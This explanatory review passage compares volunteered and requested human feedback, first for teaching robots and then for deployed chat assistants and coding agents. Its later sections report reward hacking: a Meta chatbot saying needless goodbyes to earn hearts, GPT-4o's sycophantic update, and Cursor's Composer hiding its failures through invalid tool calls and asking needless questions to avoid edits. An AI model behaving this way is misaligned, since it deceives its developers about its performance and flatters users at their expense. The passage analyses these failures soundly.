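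The instructions helped, mainly with the second positive example, but people did less well on the negative ones. Most lost track of which features they had already changed, and either stopped too early or kept testing the agent until they found an example it was unsure about. An active learner can take over the task of choosing negative examples.

Cakmak and Thomaz therefore ran a second experiment in which the teacher could press a button labelled "Any questions?". Ten people used the button as they wished. Another ten gave the two opening examples, then pressed the button and answered the agent's questions. Everyone in the second group taught the concept exactly, using the fewest possible examples or close to it.

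The measure of teaching quality was the improvement in accuracy from each example, divided by the largest improvement any example could have produced at that point. A perfect choice scores 1 and a redundant one scores 0. The group that combined instructions with questions averaged close to 1, significantly higher than the other three groups. One of those groups had only instructions and another had only questions, so the combination probably explains the higher score. But the groups were small, and two came from the earlier experiment.

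The button also helped people know when to stop, because they could press it until the agent had no more questions, whereas Simon's teachers often carried on for no benefit. This works when the set of possible rules is limited and the teacher makes no mistakes. A kitchen robot would rarely run out of questions, so its designers would need another signal that further teaching is no longer worth the effort.

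### Calling the teacher away from other work

In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) consider a teacher much like the one in the cup robot example. The person gives feedback while a robot puts away four cups, then turns to the sink and misses the robot's first attempt to put away a plate.

Their method builds on policy shaping, which treats each "good" or "bad" as a vote for or against an action. In an earlier version called AMPS, the teacher decides when to watch. While the teacher is watching, the robot is equally likely to choose an action the teacher has never seen or one the teacher has approved. When nobody is watching, it chooses only approved actions, if there are any.

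The newer version, Active AMPS, also lets the robot request attention. It does so before its next action if two conditions hold:

- The robot has taken at least a set number of actions since its last request.
- No action in the current state has received more "good" verdicts than "bad" ones.

(The pseudocode in the paper reverses the second condition, but the version in the text is the one that fits the results.)

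Suppose the cup robot is holding a plate and has two shelves to choose from. The top shelf has one "good" and one "bad", and the bottom shelf has one "bad". Neither has a positive balance, so the robot calls the teacher. One more "good" for the top shelf would end the requests in that situation. This saves the teacher a lot of attention, but a single mistaken "good" could stop the robot from asking, and it won't ask whether the other shelf might be better.

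Kessler Faulkner and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated teacher and a robot that sorted four cups by colour. Active AMPS could request attention at most once every three actions. The comparison version received attention after a fixed number of actions. Over 100 rounds of the task, Active AMPS collected 11.0% more total reward than the comparison version and received attention for an average of 18.7 actions instead of 184.7. This is good evidence that the robot chose useful moments to ask, but not that robot requests work better than feedback the teacher volunteers, because the simulated teacher never decided when to look.

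The study with people did include that comparison. Twelve people divided their time between teaching a real robot to sort cups and copying out lists of eight-letter words at a table facing away from it. Each person completed three rounds, in varying order. In one round, they chose when to watch the robot. In the other two, the robot called them, either on a fixed schedule or by the Active AMPS rule.

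| | Person decides | Fixed schedule | Active AMPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot actions that received feedback (of 12) | 5.83 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Words copied | 76.75 | 120.17 | 136.25 |
| Annoyance (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| "How well did the robot learn?" (1 to 4) | 2.92 | 2.67 | 2.83 |

People who chose when to watch gave nearly twice as much feedback as Active AMPS requested, and copied far fewer words. Both differences were statistically significant, but the differences in the ratings were not.

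The fixed schedule alone raised the number of words from 77 to 120, nearly three quarters of the total improvement, so most of this gain did not depend on the robot choosing its moments well. For each action they did not watch, people copied about 15 words when the robot called them and about 12 when they had to decide for themselves when to watch. Having to keep the robot in mind may have slowed them down even when they weren't watching it, but the study did not measure this directly.

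Kessler Faulkner and colleagues continued each robot's training in simulation, without feedback, and found no significant difference in learning between the three rounds. The test was very unlikely to detect one, because each round lasted only 12 robot actions, after 47 actions of pre-training, and Active AMPS made on average just one request fewer than the fixed schedule. The study shows that requests can free a teacher's time over about a quarter of an hour, but not that the robot would keep learning as well with half the feedback.

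The robot always waited for the teacher to arrive before acting, so the study could not show what happens when a teacher ignores a request. Making a robot wait for permission to continue may be safe, but it may also slow the robot down.

### One person and three robots

Watching becomes more demanding when a person is responsible for several robots. Hoque and colleagues studied this with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robot arms. Each arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg, and the person could take control of an arm with a keyboard.

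ThriftyDAgger asks the human to take over when a situation is new to the robot or likely to end in failure. It measures novelty by training five copies of the policy on different samples of human demonstrations and comparing how much their proposed actions differ. It measures risk by estimating the chance that the robot will complete the task. Both measures are useful because familiar situations can still be difficult. A robot that handles cups may have seen a narrow gap between two glasses many times and still knock one over. The designer sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the system adjusts its thresholds to match.

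Participants used each of four methods for 350 time steps, in random order. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and decided when to step in. With the other three, they played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. SafeDAgger requests help when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger uses the same prediction but keeps the person in control for longer.

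| Method | Who decides | Tasks completed | Takeovers | Steps driven by the person | Time at the controls | Pairs of cards found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | 533 s | No game |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 448 s | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 415 s | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 365 s | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure, and the gap in completed tasks is large compared with the variation between people. But SafeDAgger did worse than leaving the decision to the person. Whether letting the robot decide is an improvement therefore depends on how well the robot can tell when it needs help.

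People also reported more mental demand and frustration with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two. With HG-DAgger, they found it tiring to keep track of three robots at once, even though they had no card game to play. Their time at the controls was only part of their work, because they had to watch the robots for the whole session, about 793 seconds. ThriftyDAgger sessions lasted about 626 seconds, and people spent more than four minutes of that away from the controls.

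The burden formula, $B = C \cdot (L + I)$, leaves out this watching. If each takeover costs 10 steps in switching over and back, the table gives:

- HG-DAgger: $10.6 \times 10 + 198 = 304$
- SafeDAgger: $22.1 \times 10 + 234 = 455$
- LazyDAgger: $10.0 \times 10 + 220 = 320$
- ThriftyDAgger: $7.9 \times 10 + 179 = 258$

By this measure, HG-DAgger is slightly less of a burden than LazyDAgger, but people found it clearly more demanding.

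The number of completed tasks includes those that a person helped with, so it doesn't measure how much the robots learned. Hoque and colleagues tested that in separate experiments with an expert supervisor. After training on the ring task, a robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. However, the expert had controlled the robot for about 4,150 steps during ThriftyDAgger training and about 1,700 during HG-DAgger training, so the better result may be partly due to the extra demonstrations. In a block-stacking task, HG-DAgger did slightly better, with 56 successes against 52. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10. The amount of human control was similar in the cable task, but 15 attempts are too few to tell which method is better.

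### The cost of switching

People controlled the robots for a similar number of steps with SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, but SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often. They found its short, frequent interruptions frustrating because they made little progress in the card game and kept having to help the robots in what felt like very similar situations.

*LazyDAgger* uses two thresholds to reduce how often control switches between the robot and the person. The robot asks for help when it predicts a large difference between its own action and the person's. It takes back control only when the actual difference falls below a much lower threshold. With a single threshold, a robot near the borderline can hand over control, take it back a moment later and then ask for help again.

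Longer takeovers can require more work from the person, so whether they reduce the burden depends on how long a switch takes. In an experiment with a real robot that smoothed and folded fabric, the LazyDAgger rule led to 21 switches and 43 human actions over ten attempts, compared with 53 switches and 34 human actions for the SafeDAgger rule. (Handing over control and taking it back count as separate switches.) LazyDAgger required 32 fewer switches but 9 more actions, so it reduced the burden as long as a switch took more than $9/32 \approx 0.28$ of the time needed for an action. The person entered each action by pointing and clicking, which is quick, so almost any interruption would take longer than that. LazyDAgger also completed the task in eight of the ten attempts, compared with two for SafeDAgger.

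The advantage was less certain in three simulated walking tasks, where another program stood in for the supervisor. In one task, LazyDAgger was less of a burden no matter how quick the switches were. In the other two, it was less of a burden only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions in one and 7.6 in the other. Someone already holding the controls might find several brief requests less work than one long takeover.

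### Verdicts about safety

Coroiu and colleagues built a virtual-reality workshop in which 23 people gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a robot's distance from others whenever they liked, and 21 did so when the system prompted them. Afterwards, everyone filled in questionnaires about how safe and in control they had felt.

| | Volunteered | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts per person | 5.24 | 9.22 |
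| Share that were positive | 78% | 93% |

The requests produced 76% more verdicts. The groups did not clearly differ in mental workload or in the time people spent on each verdict, so the extra feedback seemed to add little burden.

However, the requested verdicts were almost unrelated to how safe people felt. Coroiu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that relates each person's share of positive verdicts to their questionnaire answers. Among people who volunteered feedback, feeling one unit safer on the study's scale went with nearly three times the odds of a positive verdict. Someone who gave 78% positive verdicts would then give about 91%. Among people who answered prompts, the same difference went with only about 7% higher odds.

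The difference between the groups is fairly uncertain, with an estimate of 1.0 in the model's logarithmic units and a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.9. When 93% of verdicts are positive, they also vary too little to reflect much. The wording of the prompts, as well as their timing, may have made the answers more positive. The prompts asked whether the robot had kept "sufficient" distance, and since the robots always stopped before a collision, people could reasonably say yes even if they had felt uneasy.

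Coroiu and colleagues also conclude that volunteered feedback was more sensitive to physical danger, which they measured by how soon the robot would have hit the person on its current course. Their estimates do not support this. In the prompted group, a shorter time to collision made a thumbs-up slightly less likely, as one would expect, while in the volunteering group it made almost no difference. Both results are too uncertain to rely on, but if anything they suggest that prompted feedback was more sensitive.

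Another problem is that Coroiu and colleagues excluded four of the 48 people who completed the experiment because they gave no feedback. These four were probably in the group that had to volunteer it, since the others were prompted. In a real workshop, a system that relied on volunteered feedback would learn nothing from such people, even if they felt unsafe. The participants also worked at the research institute that ran the study. Standard navigation software controlled the robot, and the verdicts never trained it. The experiment shows that volunteered verdicts can be better evidence about people's feelings, but it didn't test whether a robot would learn better behaviour from them.

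### Why the results differ

A whiteboard beside the robot reminded Simon's teachers what a "house" was, so their answers to its questions were as reliable as the labels they volunteered. They could not clearly see the gaps in Simon's knowledge, but Simon could calculate them. In the workshop, the feedback was about the person's own sense of safety. Only the person knew when the robot had made them uneasy, so a prompt after every third crate would coincide with such a moment only by chance.

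That makes the workshop a poor test of well-chosen queries. The software recorded how close the robot came to people, so the system could have asked its question just after a close pass. This timing would probably have drawn more negative answers, but it would still have missed anything that made people uneasy for other reasons, such as a robot approaching from behind, unless the designers had anticipated it.

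Whether teachers have other work also affects how the two arrangements compare. Simon's teachers had nothing else to do, so its questions could improve their examples but could not free their time. When people had words to copy or cards to match, they gained a great deal from being called, even on a fixed schedule. People in the workshop also had a job, but the robot worked right beside them, so they could notice its behaviour without leaving the crates and volunteer feedback with little extra effort.

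Calling people only when necessary works only if the robot can detect when it needs them. When people had to watch three robots at once, ThriftyDAgger's requests for help led to much better results than letting the supervisors decide when to step in, while SafeDAgger's led to worse results. The block-stacking result suggests that an expert watching a single robot might well have judged when to step in as accurately as ThriftyDAgger. The advantage of good requests should therefore grow with the number of robots per person.

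### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares volunteered ratings with preference queries, and no published study seems to do so while keeping everything else equal. The closest is *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), in which people choose their own comparisons.

Their interface displays all the recorded behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The person picks two groups of clips and decides which group is better. Lines on the chart suggest comparisons on which the reward models disagree, but the person can ignore them. The system turns each decision into several preferences. If one group has eight clips and the other five, it forms eight pairs, so that every clip appears at least once.

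In an evaluation with ten experts, this interface produced 86.7% more preferences than the standard method, in which the system picks single pairs. It led to a better policy in 7 of 10 sessions. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would happen about 17% of the time, and Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that the difference is statistically significant. The experts also compared groups instead of pairs, so any benefit could come from the larger number of preferences rather than from letting the experts choose the comparisons.

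Their simulations separate these two changes. Each simulated teacher made 400 comparisons in six tasks. Letting the teacher choose the groups gave better average results than letting the system choose them, but the difference was not significant. The advantage was much larger when all the methods used the same number of preferences. Teacher-chosen groups then scored 0.92, system-chosen pairs 0.58 and system-chosen groups about 0, on a scale where the middle half of results runs from about 0 to 1.

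However, this simulated teacher selected groups using the true rewards and spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. It therefore resembled the ideal teacher in learning theory, who knows the right answer and picks examples well. A person looking at a chart of clips would first have to watch many of them to find out which were good.

The table shows which comparisons researchers have made with human participants. One row covers Koppol and colleagues' study, which compared how much effort different kinds of answer take.

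| Comparison | Study | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered or requested verdicts | Kessler Faulkner and colleagues | Too short to detect differences in learning |
| Volunteered or requested verdicts | Coroiu and colleagues | The robot did not learn |
| Volunteered or requested takeovers | Hoque and colleagues | Only people who answered requests had a second task |
| Self-chosen or system-chosen comparisons | Kompatscher and colleagues | The size of the groups also changed |
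| Requested verdicts or requested comparisons | Koppol and colleagues | The learner was imaginary |
| Volunteered verdicts or requested comparisons | None | |

Filling the last row by adding up the others would be risky. For example, requests may save more time with comparisons than with verdicts, because people can compare recorded clips whenever it suits them but must be present to give a verdict on a robot at work.

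A proper test would need four groups of teachers, one for each combination of feedback type (verdicts or comparisons) and case selection (by the teacher or by the system). All four would have to judge recordings from the same learning agent, so that timing did not differ between them. The fairest measure would be how well the agent performs after each teacher has spent an hour in total, including time spent looking for something to judge. A fifth group could give verdicts while watching the agent live, to show how much of the difference comes from timing.

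## Volunteered ratings and requested comparisons in deployed chat assistants

Companies that run chat assistants could run the missing experiment, because they can collect volunteered ratings and requested comparisons from the same users, but none seems to have published one. Some have described how they use ratings and what went wrong, and researchers have begun to train models on things people do anyway, such as correcting a reply or keeping a piece of code.

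### Where the ratings and comparisons come from

ChatGPT users can give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation that someone rates, even if that person has opted out of training. Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a rating. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and may train on it.

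Developers request comparisons from paid labellers and from users. Meta trains reward models on expert annotators' choices between pairs of replies. Google occasionally shows users of AI Studio, its site for trying out models, two replies side by side and asks which is better. OpenAI does the same in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists these preferences, thumbs ratings and usage patterns among the measures the company uses to test new models on a small number of users.

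Companies disclose little about how much each kind of feedback affects their assistants. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users, human trainers and researchers as sources of training data, but gives no amounts or weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of ChatGPT's behaviour comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much from requested comparisons.

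### Who clicks

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 replies, of which 60% satisfy the person who asked. Satisfied people rate 3% of the time and dissatisfied people 1% of the time:

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Share that people rate | 3% | 1% |
| Ratings | 180 thumbs up | 40 thumbs down |
| Ratings divided by that share | 6,000 | 4,000 |

The apparent approval rate is $180/220 \approx 82\%$, but only 60% of the replies were satisfactory. Dividing each count by its response rate, as in the last row, recovers the true 60%.

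The difficulty is that the company sees the 180 and the 40 but usually doesn't know the 3% and the 1%. Only their ratio matters. If satisfied people are $r$ times as likely to rate as dissatisfied people, the true satisfaction rate is

$$\frac{180}{180 + 40r}$$

This gives 60% when $r = 3$ and 33% when $r = 9$. If dissatisfied people are instead three times as likely to rate, it gives 93%. The 220 clicks are consistent with all three cases, and collecting more would not narrow the range.

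A company could estimate the satisfaction rate by asking a random sample of users. If it asked 200 people and all of them answered, the result would usually fall within about 7 percentage points of the true rate of 60%. If most of them dismissed the question, the company would again have to guess how those who answered differed from those who didn't.

A constant bias would do less harm when a developer compares two versions of an assistant, but a new version can change which users leave ratings. Suppose one new version satisfies 65% of people, with the same response rates as before. It gets 195 thumbs up and 35 thumbs down, an approval rate of 85%. Another still satisfies 60%, but its warmer tone raises the response rate of satisfied people from 3% to 4%. It gets 240 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, an approval rate of 86%. A developer who relied on approval rates would choose the second version,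 even though it satisfies fewer people.

### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta similarly trained its chatbot on "Love" reactions, hearts that people can add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% and labelling every other reply 0. This treats a missing heart as a sign that the user didn't love the reply, even though nearly all replies go without one.

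The reward model was very good at predicting what it was built to predict. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. Han and colleagues then combined it with two other reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and varied only the weight on hearts. They compared the results in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions:

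| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The largest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of its replies.

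The rise in "bye" is a case of *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When trained with the highest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye at every turn to people who had not finished.

A model trained on the paid annotators' comparisons produced the helpfulness scores, so part of the 16% drop could reflect a difference in taste between annotators and users. But the needless goodbyes suggest that the chatbot did get worse in some ways. Han and colleagues also found that the heart model sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing a request. They filtered out such examples, which helped only slightly, and relied on the safety reward to counteract the problem.

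### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

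In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's longer account, published on 2 May, describes an update that combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

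OpenAI initially concluded that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thinks it probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI does not say what the primary signal was or how much each change contributed, so the episode does not isolate the effect of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

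OpenAI's automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and users in its A/B test seemed to like the updated model. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively. It later called this the wrong decision.

That response could have come from volunteered thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, requested side-by-side choices or usage patterns, and OpenAI does not report these separately. If people like flattery, asking them to compare two replies might not expose the problem. OpenAI also needed a measure of behaviour that did not depend on what users liked at the time.

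OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, even when metrics look good, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. It also said it was revising how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

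### What requested comparisons miss

Paid labellers judge whatever the company sends them, which largely avoids the bias that arises when only some users choose to give feedback. But they are not the people who asked the questions. A labeller comparing two replies about a leaking tap can say which is clearer, but the person with the tap finds out which one stops the leak. Han and colleagues argue that labellers follow guidelines written by researchers, and that their judgements may not reflect what everyday users want.

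Asking users to compare replies solves that problem but creates others. On OpenAI's forum, one user complains of having to choose between two pieces of code before being able to copy and test either (*Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"*). Another describes choosing between replies that were practically identical or both wrong (*Stupid Feature*). A third objects to doing unpaid testing and deletes the chat whenever a comparison appears (*Give users an option to opt out of response selection*).

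Three complaints don't show how common these problems are. But the coding example shows that even a user with a stake in the answer can't give a useful comparison if asked too early. The user who deletes the chat also drops out of the sample, as may many others who find the questions annoying.

### Learning from corrections

People also give feedback by continuing the conversation. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again with some feedback, such as a clarification or a request for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Chat users give far more corrections than praise, unlike the people who taught Sophie to bake.

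Jin and colleagues turned these corrections into comparisons. Their system prompts a model to rewrite the unsatisfactory reply using the user's follow-up, then treats the rewrite as better than the original. It trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, together with a summary of each user's preferences from past chats. The model therefore receives the user's volunteered feedback as a preference between two replies.

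An AI judge compared the trained model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's history into account. The model won 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. A version that rewrote the replies without seeing the feedback reached 46.3%, so most of the gain did not come from the feedback. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of following instructions, the two versions scored almost the same, at 35.2% and 34.7%. The corrections seem to have mainly helped the model suit individual users.

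The gain also depended on discarding bad data. When Jin and colleagues did not filter the data with reward models, the improvement in the comparison with ChatGPT shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got less encouraging results. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to users' requests, then trained smaller models to imitate them. These are the scores for one model, Vicuna-7B, with requests from WildChat:

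| Training replies | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (long, complex requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| To requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| To the same requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best score on the short questions, but on the complex ones it left the model worse than no training did. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the person wants. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

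Liu and colleagues found that users often praise a model for complying with an inappropriate request. *WildReward* (2026) describes cases where users complain about a correct refusal. Training on either reaction would teach the model to refuse too rarely.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid sorting messages into praise and complaints. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. The method shows the model this objection and checks how it changes the probability of each *token*, or piece of text, in the original reply:

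$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the follow-up message, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the reply and $y_{<i}$ is the text before it. If the objection raises the probability of the token "YES" from 0.6 to 0.9, that token's score is $+0.41$. If it lowers the probability of the next token from 0.6 to 0.06, that token's score is $-2.3$. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, so a single complaint can correct part of a reply without changing the rest.

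Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and Qwen3-4B's rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, although Qwen3-4B got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts. The other two models improved by about a point. The gains are modest, but the method needs no labels or separate reward model.

### Updating a system from live use

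These three experiments used fixed logs, so people could not react to the improved model. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps training a personal assistant while people use it. A second model uses the user's next message to judge whether the last reply was good, and extracts a hint if the user said what should have been different. The assistant adapted in about 10 sessions when three users shared a model, and in 15 when each had a separate model. Existing tools that only store notes about the user also took 15. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people would give such consistent feedback.

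Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has done this with real users. Its Tab model suggests code as people type, and they press a key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

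$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's length.

Cursor collects data and releases an updated model every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, people therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$ times as many) with fewer distractions, and they taught the model without any extra effort.

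Accepting a suggestion shows only that the code looked good enough to keep at the time. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues also track whether edits by Composer, Cursor's coding agent, stay in the project and whether people send dissatisfied follow-ups. They can release a new version every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of edits that stayed rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. They don't give the underlying rates or sample sizes, so it is hard to judge how much these changes matter to users.

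Composer also learned to exploit gaps in its feedback. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded examples in which it made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make these requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this kept the failures out of its training data. In effect, it was selecting which of its mistakes received feedback. Counting invalid requests as failures fixed the problem.

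In another case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. Asking then has a higher expected reward than editing whenever an edit is more likely to be bad than good, even if the answer would not help. Composer's rate of editing fell sharply until Jackson and colleagues noticed and changed the reward, though they don't say how. One possible remedy is to penalize the agent for each question, as Bıyık and colleagues do to determine whether another comparison is worth a person's time.
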